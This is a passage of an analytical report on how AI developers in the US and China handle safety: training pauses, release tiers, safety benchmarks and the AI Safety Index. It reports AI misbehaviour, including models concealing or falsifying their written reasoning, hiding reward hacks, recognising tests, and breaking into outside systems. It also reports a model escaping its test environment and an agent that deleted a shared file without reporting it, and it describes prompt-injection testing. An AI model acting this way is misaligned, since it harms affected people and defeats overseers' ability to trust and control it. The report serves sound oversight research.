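OpenAI had commercial reasons both to pause training and to continue. Liu (2026) reported in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* that some people online thought the August pause was marketing, while others wondered whether companies might use safety to explain away a training run that had gone badly.

OpenAI was also falling behind Anthropic. Its revenue grew by 18% between the first and second quarters of 2026, to $6.7 billion, but Anthropic's second-quarter revenue was above $11.5 billion. OpenAI's operating loss widened over the same period, from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion. A company that is behind loses more than the leader does if it slows down alone, but it also gains more if everyone slows down. In September, Altman told staff that OpenAI might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals.

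A shortage of computing power could be another motive, because chips that are not training a new model can serve paying customers. Siddiqui (2026) noted in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan because demand for Astra was so high. But this is a poor explanation for the August pause, because Astra was not yet on sale.

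Ordinary self-interest probably mattered too. OpenAI's models had broken into another company's computers, and a second attack of that size could have brought lawsuits, lost customers and new laws. Even leaders who cared only about profit would have had good reason to be careful.

The slowdown on Astra is the most convincing case, because OpenAI wrote the rule before it knew which model would trigger it. But the rule had limits, because OpenAI set the threshold, judged when its new safeguards were good enough, and stood to profit from deciding that they were. By early September, about four weeks after its first warning, OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the critical threshold, the first model it had rated that high, and had begun releasing it. Fortune (2026) reported that within days of the launch OpenAI was publicly discussing whether AI development should slow down.

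### Anthropic's postponed training run

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next frontier model from November to January. He said that no particular incident had prompted the delay of at least six weeks (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Anthropic wanted time to improve the security around its models and their alignment, meaning how reliably they behave as people intend.

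Rojas (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff from teams that make models more capable to safety projects. The company said it postponed some product launches too. According to Gangwar (2026) in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, it will also wait 14 days before using a new model to help improve later ones. The wait matters because a faulty model could pass its faults on to a successor it helps build before anyone notices them.

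Amodei presents these steps as part of a "Race to the Top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that a careful company can push its rivals to be careful by competing with them. His main example is recruitment. When a candidate chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks the candidate to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that once a few people have done so, those companies "become much more interested" in the practice.

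If he is right, competition for staff offsets some of the pressure in the race models. The mechanism is plausible because skilled researchers are scarce, but the evidence comes from the head of the company that benefits. It also works only for practices that candidates can see and care about, so a public pledge would attract recruits more easily than a dull improvement in how staff report faults.

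Amodei admits to a tension in this strategy. A company has more influence over its rivals' habits when it is ahead, but by staying ahead it speeds up the whole field. A company that believes it is the most careful competitor could use the same reasoning to justify almost any acceleration. Outsiders can therefore learn more from what Anthropic gives up for safety than from its reasons for racing.

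By that standard, the November delay is real but modest, since it lasted only six weeks and did not affect the models already on sale. Half of its stated purpose, better security, also serves the company directly by making it harder for a rival or a foreign government to steal a model that Anthropic spent a great deal to build. The staff transfers are harder to explain commercially, because those people had been doing the work that brings in new customers.

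The political scientist Dave Karpf had already questioned Anthropic's motives in September, after Amodei's first essay calling for a slowdown. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race. A slowdown could help protect that lead. In a newsletter the same day, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he wrote that Amodei was very concerned about AI's dangers but not concerned enough to delay the stock market listing.

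Karpf also doubted the value of the outside evaluators whom Anthropic has let in. Amodei compared them to bank supervisors, but bank supervisors are backed by a government that can impose penalties. In his November essay, Amodei partly answers this objection by calling for compulsory testing by government agencies or bodies they license, and for a law that would block training when safety falls behind. Until such a law exists, evaluators inside Anthropic can't make the company stop, though they can see much more than the public can.

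### Selling the safer version

Anthropic has also restricted who may use its strongest models. It limited the first Mythos model to selected organisations in April 2026, then began selling the same underlying model in two forms. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic's November 2026 announcement, explains that anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse for hacking and biology. Organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. OpenAI has its own "trusted access" programme for people who defend computer systems.

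Anthropic's arrangement reduces misuse without costing the company most of its sales, which makes it easier to sustain than a pause. It also has commercial advantages. A model the company describes as too dangerous for the public gets a lot of attention, and large organisations may value early access to it. A company short of computing power would also want to limit the number of users. These incentives make the restriction weaker evidence that the company is willing to lose money for safety, although they do not make it less useful to the people it protects.

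Restricting a model's release doesn't address the danger it poses inside the company. OpenAI had never planned to sell the prototype responsible for much of the Hugging Face attack. A company may even use a withheld model more intensively for its own research, which speeds up development while the decision to withhold it looks cautious to the public.

### What the staff say

In 2024, Jan Leike complained that safety at OpenAI had lost out to "shiny products". By late 2026, staff at OpenAI and Anthropic were arguing about whether some models should exist at all. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. They told her that many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful models. Some employees thought researchers would solve the problem,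 while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

Their worries were partly technical. Models learn to exploit weaknesses in the tests used to reward them, and researchers have relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch this. According to Mills's sources, the most advanced internal models sometimes conceal their reasoning or write a misleading version. If a safety team can no longer trust the written reasoning, it will find it harder to prove that a model is dangerous at the time when the company most wants to release it.

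Employees also told Mills they feared executives would put profits first, and several thought their leaders no longer understood how serious the dangers were. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back even to its own disadvantage.

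Anonymous interviews can't show how common these fears are, and worried people are more likely to talk to a reporter. But the accounts are consistent with what some senior staff say openly. In September Anthropic's alignment lead wrote that development was quickly becoming too fast for the company to keep safe. He could write this under his own name while holding the job, which is a good sign about how Anthropic treats dissent, though what he wrote is less reassuring about the pace of its work.

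The pressure may have had some effect. Resignations, public warnings from former researchers and news of the security incidents all preceded Altman's discussion of a joint pause in September. Anthropic announced its delay six days after Mills's article, but the article did not cause the delay, because the company's spokesperson had already mentioned it to her. Nobody outside the companies can separate the influence of staff from that of the incidents that alarmed them.

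### Google reports its own mistake

In October 2026, Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* described an error that had harmed nobody. During one training run, Google had accidentally penalised a model for what it wrote in its reasoning about taking shortcuts. The model then discussed its shortcuts openly 61% less often, and the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

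Google's disclosure is useful to other developers, who could make the same mistake and believe their model had improved. It is close to what James Reason meant by a reporting culture. No victim had forced Google to speak, whereas Hugging Face's announcement had put pressure on OpenAI.

The mistake was also easy for Google to admit because it supported an existing policy. Google presented it as an example of why it deliberately avoids penalising models for their written reasoning. A harder test would be an admission that made customers hesitate or delayed a launch. OpenAI's account of its missed warnings comes closer, although it appeared after the harm had occurred.

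### What Anthropic's stock market listing changes

Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026 and raised about $81 billion, the most ever raised in an initial public offering. Its shareholders can now compare its sales with its rivals' every quarter and sell if they are disappointed. A long delay would be more visible, and employees who own shares would lose money if the price fell. This could make it harder for staff to argue for a pause, or for managers to agree to one.

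The listing also gives Anthropic more to lose. The company was worth about $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, so a lawsuit or a serious accident could cost its owners a great deal. Public companies must also tell investors about important risks, and shareholders can sue if a company misleads them. These duties may bring out some bad news that a private company would have kept to itself. But they protect investors, to whom danger to other people matters only so far as it affects the share price.

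Thorbecke (2026) argues in *The AI arms race has a new front* that shareholders have another reason to support safety, because a company can't please investors if its products are too dangerous to release. This gives shareholders more reason to support research that makes a powerful model safe enough to sell than a decision never to build it.

Before the listing, Anthropic tried to protect its leaders from shareholder pressure. Yicai reported in August that the company planned to give its founders extra voting power and to use a trust as a further safeguard. This arrangement can let founders accept a loss for the sake of safety, as Liang's control of DeepSeek could in principle. It would also leave investors few ways to stop founders they thought were being reckless.

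The evidence on how shareholders will behave covers only a few weeks. Anthropic's shares fell below the offer price within a week of the listing. By 4 December, four days after Amodei announced the delay, they stood about 45% above it, according to Fortune. The rise suggests that a six-week postponement by a company ahead of its rivals did not frighten investors. It doesn't show that they welcomed the delay, because the company also published several impressive research results in those same days. A delay of a year, or one that let OpenAI take the lead, would be a much harder test.

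## What do Chinese AI developers do about safety?

Chinese AI companies test their chatbots before releasing them to the public because regulators require it, but they seldom publish tests for serious dangers. In December 2026, DeepSeek published rules on when it will withhold a model's weights, and MiniMax held back some of a new model's abilities. Before that, outsiders had to judge the industry mainly by voluntary pledges, tests by state-backed institutes, and how little the companies disclosed.

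### How often do they publish safety tests?

In October 2026 SemiAnalysis, a Californian research firm, reported on 857 models released between 2021 and 15 September 2026 by nine leading Chinese companies: Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, StepFun, Tencent and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu). According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), which relays a Reuters report, the companies had published a safety result for the specific model for 31 releases, or 3.6%. Only nine of those results were available at or before launch. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 releases.

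SecurityLab's *Дешевле, злее и без соплей* (2026), a Russian account of the study, explains that a result counted only if it concerned a particular version of a model. The result could cover harmful answers, attempts to get round safeguards, privacy, refusals or dangerous abilities. If a company released one model in eight sizes and published tests of only the largest, this method would presumably count one success and seven failures. A company that releases many small models would therefore look worse than one that releases a few large ones, even if both tested their strongest model equally well.

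The age of the models doesn't explain the gap. The count starts in 2021, so it includes many old models that could do little harm, but 93% of the releases of reasoning models, a recent type that works through a problem in writing before answering, had no published results either.

When companies did publish safety results, they often did so after launch. This happened with 16 releases, with a median delay of 42 days and a maximum of 349. DeepSeek, for example, released R1 in January 2025 and published a safety assessment of it that September, alongside an article in *Nature*. The model's weights had by then been publicly available for eight months.

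The few results available at launch included little about catastrophic risks. Only three of the nine documents covered a model's ability to help with hacking or biological weapons. The document for Z.ai's GLM-5.3 came closest to a proper assessment of these dangers.

Companies may have run tests they never published. Any company that opens a chatbot to the Chinese public has to test it for forbidden content, so many of the 813 models had probably had some testing. SemiAnalysis measured disclosure, which is one sign of a safety culture, but its figures don't measure how many models went untested.

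SemiAnalysis isn't known to have counted American releases in the same way, so there is no American figure to compare with the 3.6%. American companies have also published late, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro. A fair comparison would include their small and experimental models too.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) grades companies from different countries on one scale. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI's dangers, placed Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind at the top. The three companies with failing grades were China's DeepSeek, an American company and France's Mistral, which came last. The best American companies were therefore well ahead of DeepSeek. The index gives credit for transparency, so, like the SemiAnalysis count, it may underrate a company that is careful in private.

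### Safety as compliance

One possible explanation for the thin record comes from conversations at the 2026 World AI Conference in Shanghai, where Graylin and colleagues concluded that China's frontier labs generally treat safety as a legal obligation and not as a research priority of their own. The labs follow the government's rules and already find them burdensome. Since those rules deal mostly with content, a lab can meet all of them without studying whether its model could help someone make a weapon. Loss of human control was "largely absent from lab priorities", though some Chinese safety institutions were paying it more attention.

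Several people at the conference blamed American export controls. They argued that a lab short of chips has less computing power for testing and is more likely to cut corners, so the United States would sell China more chips if it cared about safety.

The argument is somewhat persuasive for safety work that uses a lot of computing power, such as OpenAI's new monitoring. But a chip shortage can't explain why a company would withhold finished results, since publishing takes almost no computing power. The people making this argument also want the controls lifted for commercial reasons. If a lab regards safety as a legal duty, it would probably use most of any extra chips to build a stronger model.

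Clement Neo, co-founder of Neo Research, told the South China Morning Post that Western labs such as Anthropic had invested heavily in alignment research, while Chinese labs had concentrated on capability benchmarks. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports his comments in connection with evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it. A model that behaves well only during tests can pass them and still be dangerous.

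Models developed outside China also show evaluation awareness. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus scored nearly 80% on Neo's measure, the highest of any model tested. But a company is less likely to notice the problem if its staff are mainly trying to reach a regulator's pass mark.

Competition also affects individual researchers. In September 2026, Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who writes the low-level code that makes models run efficiently, published a blog post about being replaced by the technology he was building. He expected AI to match his work within six months or a year. He reasoned that other companies' models would end his career even if he slowed down, so he had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race, too" (translated by Zhang, 2026, in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*).

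This is the reasoning described in the race models, applied to a single employee. Liu Shengyu also thought the greater danger was that a few companies would keep the best AI for themselves, and he particularly didn't want Anthropic to control it. He saw cheap, open models as protection against this. Someone with this view could sincerely believe that withholding a model's weights is more dangerous than releasing them. One blog post can't show how common the view is at DeepSeek, but it is a reason not to assume that every open release reflects indifference to safety.

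### What 17 companies promised

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed a set of voluntary safety commitments. They included DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and Zhipu. An industry alliance with close ties to CAICT, the industry ministry's research institute, organised the pledge. The companies promised to:

- set up teams responsible for safety and security
- test their models for faults, including by attacking them
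- protect the data they use
- secure the computers and software that models run on
- tell the public more about what their models can do and where they fail
- support research on the dangers of the most advanced systems

The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, compared these promises with those of Western companies and found enough agreement to offer an informal route towards international rules. The promises are most similar on testing and security. But the Chinese pledge lacks the most demanding part of the commitments that companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024, which was to define intolerable levels of risk and not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below them.

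Zhipu signed the Seoul commitments too. It was supposed to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit in February 2025 but missed that date, as did some signatories outside China. None of the 12 company frameworks that METR compared later that year was Chinese.

Outsiders can check only some of the 17 companies' promises. They may see little evidence of whether a company has set up a safety team or protected its data. Disclosure is easier to check, and the companies' record on it is poor. The SemiAnalysis count covers only nine companies and includes nearly four years before the pledge, so it can't establish exactly how poor. A count of releases since December 2024 would be a better test.

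The promise on testing is also in doubt. When DeepSeek released V3.2, about a year after signing, Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* criticised the company over its safety testing. Transformer thought V3.2 was probably not capable enough to be dangerous, but argued that some later model will be, and that a company that doesn't test won't know which one until people have already downloaded it.

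No one can enforce the pledge. A company that breaks it might be embarrassed, but only if outsiders can tell. The other commitments therefore depend on the commitment to transparency.

### Shanghai AI Laboratory's red and yellow lines

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a public research institute, published the most detailed Chinese framework for frontier AI risks in July 2025, written with Concordia AI. The framework covers identifying risks, setting thresholds, testing models, adding safeguards and assigning responsibility. For each risk, the developer considers where people will use the model, who or what might cause the harm, and which of the model's abilities would make the harm possible.

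The framework uses two kinds of threshold. A yellow line is an early warning, and a red line marks a danger that nobody should accept. They divide models into three zones:

| Zone | What the developer should do |
|---|---|
| Green | Release the model normally and keep watching it |
| Yellow | Strengthen the safeguards and control who can use the model |
| Red | Suspend development, release or both |

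The laboratory applied its own framework to recent models from China and abroad, and found none in the red zone. Most were in the yellow zone for persuasion and manipulation, but none had reached the yellow line for hacking. The laboratory couldn't rule out that most models were in the yellow zone for biological and chemical dangers, and it wanted more detailed study. Its openness about this uncertainty suggests that the report wasn't meant only to reassure.

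A newer version, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), examines hacking, manipulation, strategic deception, uncontrolled AI research and self-replication in more demanding situations, including with agents that change their own memory and tools as they work. Chinese researchers therefore know about dangers close to those that worry staff at OpenAI and Anthropic.

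But the results go out of date quickly. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems a year after the laboratory's first round of tests, so a green rating for hacking in 2025 is weak evidence about the risk from a model released in 2026. Chinese companies can also ignore the laboratory's red lines unless their own managers or a regulator adopts them.

### CAICT's anonymous scores

CAICT has tested Chinese models regularly since 2024, when it published the first results of its AI Safety Benchmark. In the last quarter of that year, it tested seven language models and nine models that also handle images against various attacks, including prompt injection, which hides instructions in the material a model reads. *Abandoned?*, from the ChinAI newsletter, compared three Chinese safety benchmarks and found that CAICT's was clearly updated most regularly. Another, SuperCLUE-Safety, had not added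 new models for about a year and a half.

CAICT doesn't say publicly which company earned which score. Companies may be more willing to take part if a bad result won't embarrass them. NASA's anonymous pilot reports and INPO's private grades for nuclear plants have the same advantage.

But INPO's grades reach chief executives and an insurer, who can act on them. An anonymous table doesn't help a customer choosing between two Chinese models or a researcher who wants to know whether a company has improved. A company can still advertise its own good score, so the public is more likely to hear about good results than bad ones.

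The benchmark's updates had also become narrower than its first round. In 2026 CAICT invited companies to register for a new set of safety assessments, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. If registration is voluntary, companies that expect to do badly may stay away, and the average score will then make the industry look safer than it is.

The government is also building its own benchmark. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that the project addresses data leaks and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). Testing for these common faults will probably make products more reliable, but it won't necessarily reveal whether a model can design a weapon or escape its test environment.

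### DeepSeek's rules for releasing its models

On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a summary of its policy on "systemic risks", the dangers that could do widespread harm. It gave its reason in the opening lines, which 每日经济新闻's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策* (2026) quotes. A growing body of research, DeepSeek wrote, suggests that the most advanced models may already have the potential for such harm. The policy covers four kinds of risk:

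- cyberattacks
- chemical and biological weapons
- harmful manipulation, such as persuading or deceiving people on a large scale
- loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably steer, change or switch off a model

DeepSeek assesses the release of a model's weights separately from access through its website or API. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reports that the company must test every model it plans to release openly, with the filters that protect its online service removed. This matters because people who download the weights don't get those filters. An even harder test would involve retraining the model to remove its built-in refusals, since outsiders can do that too.

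DeepSeek evaluates what a model can do, what it tends to do, and how well its safeguards work, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线* (2026). A model that can deceive people but shows no tendency to do so poses a different problem from one that deceives them unprompted. Ability matters more for open weights, though, because a malicious user can exploit a harmful ability even if the model doesn't tend to use it unprompted.

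DeepSeek then places the model in one of three tiers for each risk. The tier depends on how the model compares with models that already exist:

| Tier | The model's ability in that area | What DeepSeek requires before it publishes the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The model passes the safety assessments that apply |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the best models that companies keep on their own computers | An analysis of how close the model comes to DeepSeek's red lines, safeguards, and approval by a committee |
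| L3 | Equal to or above the best of those restricted models | Committee approval, and a written internal record showing a sufficient margin of safety below the red line |

A model can be rated L1 for manipulation and L3 for hacking. If DeepSeek judges the remaining danger unacceptable, it can pause the release, substitute another version or remove the dangerous ability.

The L3 rule requires the people who want to release the model to show that it is safe enough. If they can't, the company withholds the weights. The written record could also make a careless decision harder to defend later. But DeepSeek keeps the record internally, so outsiders can't check how large the margin was or how it was measured.

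The committee must have at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* lists the teams they come from: management, security, legal affairs, policy, model development, product and operations. The committee may invite outside experts when it thinks they are needed.

This mix lets a red team's warning reach managers directly, without a product team summarising it first. But the committee doesn't provide independent oversight, because several members will represent people who want the release to go ahead, and all of them work for a company that Liang Wenfeng controls. The policy would be stronger if an outside member could block a release, or if the committee had to publish its reasons after approving an L3 model.

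The tiers also govern releases, not training. OpenAI's experience in July 2026 showed that a model can harm outsiders before its developer releases it, and neither the committee's vote nor the margin of safety would have prevented that harm.

DeepSeek published its rules before any model is publicly known to have tested them. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, doubts that companies will keep self-imposed promises when safety conflicts with profit. The conflict is sharper for DeepSeek than for most companies because it remains committed to open weights and built its reputation on them.

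### What happens when rivals advance?

A standard based on other companies' models changes whenever those models do. For example, on a hacking test scored out of 100, the strongest open-weight model might score 60 and the best restricted one 80. A new DeepSeek model that scored 70 would be L2, and the committee would have to approve it. If another company published the weights of a model that scored 75 a year later, a second DeepSeek model that also scored 70 would be L1 and could be released after the ordinary assessments.

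DeepSeek can also raise the threshold on its own. Once it publishes the model that scores 70, any later model that scores 69 counts as L1.

The argument for this approach, as for the similar clauses in OpenAI's and Meta's frameworks, is that withholding a model protects few people when an equally capable one is already available.

The argument is weaker than it looks for open-weight models, because a second model may be cheaper to run, work on more common chips or be easier to retrain, and so reach people who couldn't use the first. The argument also rests on the assumption that releasing the earlier model was acceptable. If a careless company releases a model that is dangerously good at hacking, every DeepSeek model that is weaker at hacking becomes L1 in that area.

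How much this matters depends on DeepSeek's red lines. If they describe fixed amounts of harm, a model in L2 or L3 still has to meet the same standard however far rivals advance, and the comparison with rivals decides only which models are examined more closely. But a model in L1 could still skip the red-line analysis because a rival's equally dangerous model is already available. DeepSeek could close this gap by adding an absolute limit for each risk and sending any model above it to the committee.

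L3 may rarely apply. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, August 2026) reported that leading Chinese AI founders thought their country was roughly two years behind the United States. Some benchmark comparisons suggest a much smaller gap, and a model can match the frontier in one area while trailing in others. But if DeepSeek stays behind the best American models in hacking and biology, most of its decisions will fall under L2. This would often include decisions about its strongest new models, because they compete to be the best open-weight models.

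DeepSeek may also find it hard to measure how capable frontier models are. Its testers can use a rival's restricted model only with the rival's safeguards in place, if the rival gives them access at all. A model that refuses to help with a biological weapon may look less capable than it is. This error would at least make DeepSeek more cautious, because its own model would seem to reach L3 sooner.

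If American companies slowed down, the threshold for L3 would stop rising and DeepSeek would reach it sooner. A pause by Anthropic or OpenAI could then lead DeepSeek to withhold weights it would otherwise have published. This is a small exception to the usual objection that American restraint simply lets Chinese rivals catch up. The exception would hold only while DeepSeek kept its current rules, which it can change.

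*Beyond the Binary*, a 2026 study of open-weight AI, also recommends tiers, but under its proposal developers would release more only as they demonstrate safety through rigorous assessment. It found no common standard for when to publish an advanced model's weights, and large differences in practice between developers and between countries. Without one, DeepSeek has to choose between comparing itself with rivals and setting a limit that they may ignore.

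### What moved the companies?

Regulators clearly had some influence on DeepSeek's policy. China's ethics-review rules require AI companies to have a committee, and the name of DeepSeek's, which translates as "AI science and technology ethics committee", closely follows official language. China's general 2023 rules on ethics review require at least seven members, the number DeepSeek chose. Those rules also call for members from outside the institution, whereas DeepSeek will invite outside experts only when necessary.

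DeepSeek may also have wanted to act before Beijing did. Cheung and Wang described an emerging official approach to open weights in which companies could publish basic models freely, but would need a security review for the most advanced ones and would have to keep the most sensitive inside China. DeepSeek's tiers are similar. A company that already examines its strongest models has a better case for being allowed to keep publishing them.

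But officials had not forced companies to close their models. Lab leaders at the Shanghai conference told Graylin and colleagues that they felt no such pressure, even as news reports described officials considering limits on foreign access. Webster (2026) notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that observers had predicted a crackdown since DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, yet companies kept releasing open models. Beijing has reasons to allow this. According to Cheung and Wang, open models help make up for China's shortage of computing power and give its chipmakers models to design for.

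China's government has also openly opposed slowing AI development. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) reports that the foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's proposal for a coordinated slowdown as "fearmongering", while state media called it a "Cold War playbook". Around the same time, the national standards committee TC260 added self-improving AI, deception of testers and escape from test environments to its voluntary safety framework. A Chinese company following these signals would pay more attention to testing and release but would have little official encouragement to pause training.

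Foreign markets may explain more of the policy's wording, since a developer that depends on foreign customers has good reason to prepare for European enforcement. "Systemic risk", for example, is a term in the EU's AI Act. The EU's code of practice requires companies to assess four dangers: hacking, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. DeepSeek's list is almost the same. The code also calls for a margin of safety and, where necessary, a published summary of the company's framework. DeepSeek did both.

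The resemblance doesn't prove that European law was the cause. DeepSeek could have borrowed a convenient list without intending to follow the rest of the code. Still, a company writing only for Chinese regulators would probably have given more space to forbidden content, which the regulators' tests mostly cover.

Reputation is harder to separate from these motives. The SemiAnalysis figures had drawn attention to Chinese companies' silence two months earlier, and OpenAI and Anthropic had announced new precautions in November. DeepSeek published its policy three days after Anthropic delayed its training run. It could hardly have designed the policy and set up a committee in three days, so Anthropic's announcement might have affected the timing but little else. Thorbecke argues more broadly that China's AI industry is finding it harder to treat safety as a minor concern.

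The best evidence that the models themselves changed a company's behaviour comes from MiniMax, which released M4, a model with 2.7 trillion parameters, in December 2026. *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma 2026) reports that during training and testing, M4 broke modern encryption methods that had no publicly known breaks and found serious flaws in widely used open-source software. It also combined several flaws to escape its test environment and attack MiniMax's own systems, which led the company to strengthen its defences.

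MiniMax restricted some of these abilities in the public version and plans to offer them to a few approved Chinese research institutions. This closely resembles what Anthropic did with Mythos and has the same commercial advantages. Ma's article also appeared in the *Global Times*, a state newspaper with an interest in presenting Chinese companies as responsible.

Even so, MiniMax told the public that its model had attacked its own network, bad news that companies usually prefer to keep private. It also gave up something by offering most customers a weaker product than it had built. The protection this provides depends on how MiniMax removed the abilities. If it only trained the model to refuse certain requests, people with the weights could probably undo that training.

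## Do the differences between American and Chinese developers come from the system they work under?

American developers score higher than Chinese ones on most published measures of safety. But the two groups also differ in how advanced their models are, how they release them and what they must tell the public. The national system probably explains part of the gap, though it can't explain why some of the best and worst results come from the same country.

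### How the AI Safety Index grades companies

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute graded nine companies on evidence gathered up to 3 June. Its staff collected material on 37 indicators in six areas and gave it to seven outside experts, including Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Yi Zeng of Renmin University in Beijing. The experts graded the areas they knew best against fixed standards, and were free to decide which indicators mattered most. The institute averaged their grades for each area, then averaged the areas. On its scale an A is 4.0, a C is 2.0 and an F is 0.

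| Company | Country | Overall score | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | US | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | US | 2.01 | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | US | 1.32 | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
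| Z.ai | China | 0.88 | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.87 | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | US | 0.65 | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | China | 0.47 | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | France | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

"Risk assessment" covers tests for dangerous abilities. "Current harms" covers safety benchmarks, real incidents and military use, and "existential safety" covers plans and research for controlling far more capable AI.

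What a company publishes affects almost every grade, because the experts worked mainly from public documents. The framework grades are based on published frameworks, and the governance grades depend partly on whether a company publishes its whistleblowing policy. Companies also earn credit for answering the institute's questionnaire. Z.ai answered it, but Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral did not. The institute concedes that its method may undervalue safety culture because culture is hard to document.

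The current-harms grades depend less on what companies publish, because outside researchers run the benchmarks. American and Chinese companies also score closest in this category. Converted to points, the American companies' letter grades average 1.48 and the Chinese companies' 1.37, compared with 1.78 and zero in risk assessment. The gap in current harms may be small partly because the experts marked American companies down for lawsuits and scandals that American courts and reporters had made public.

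Still, this pattern is some of the best evidence that the Chinese system matters. Chinese companies do fairly well on benchmarks that include the kinds of harmful answers their regulators test for, but they publish very little about help with weapons, for which the regulators set no pass mark. The experts thought all three Chinese companies' ratings largely reflected Chinese regulation rather than the companies' own leadership. In the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report* (2025), they had commended several practices that Chinese rules encourage. Those rules require companies to label AI-generated content and report incidents.

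### What tests of the models add

Outsiders can also test a model directly, which removes the advantage of a company that publishes more. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covers an open-weight model that Z.ai released in June 2026. The American government's testers found a mixture of strengths and weaknesses:

- **Hijacking:** Testers hid malicious instructions in emails, calendar entries and documents. None of 31 publicly known attacks worked on GLM-5.2. It also withstood attacks tailored to it for longer than other open-weight models did, though not for as long as closed American models.
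- **Hacking:** GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests. But it never refused in 10 tasks that involved building a working attack on software without an openly malicious purpose.
- **Biology:** It answered sensitive questions less often than the other Chinese models tested, but much more often than the American ones.

Z.ai had published no results of its own on hacking ability, hijacking or safeguards.

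CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers without extra filters, but it tested the American models' safeguards with the filters that ordinary customers get. Testing the downloaded model is a fair way to judge an open-weight release, but it is weaker evidence about how carefully Z.ai runs its own online service.

A refusal isn't always the safer outcome. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to analyse an attack by OpenAI's models because the safeguards on American models hindered the work, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026).

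Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, runs a platform that tests models from several countries. Its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, reported as the main finding for the first quarter of 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving, while safety against loss of control had stagnated. This finding describes a trend across frontier models and does not rank countries.

The platform's first report, for the third quarter of 2025, covered 15 developers worldwide. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* reports that only the Claude and GPT families consistently scored above 80 on safeguards. Both are American, but being American did not guarantee consistently high scores, because the sample also included Google DeepMind, whose models did not consistently score above 80.

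### Cheating from 0.8% to 62.8%

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the American security company Gray Swan, shows an even wider spread within one country. One of its tests measures reward hacking, in which an AI agent cheats to complete an ordinary task. In one case, an agent asked to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it. The test has 25 scenarios and repeats each variant five times, according to Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026).

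| Model | Developer | Weights | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | Closed | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | Closed | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | Closed | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | Closed | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | Closed | 18.6% |
| Four open-weight models | Various | Open | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | Closed | 50.9% |
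| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | Closed | 62.8% |

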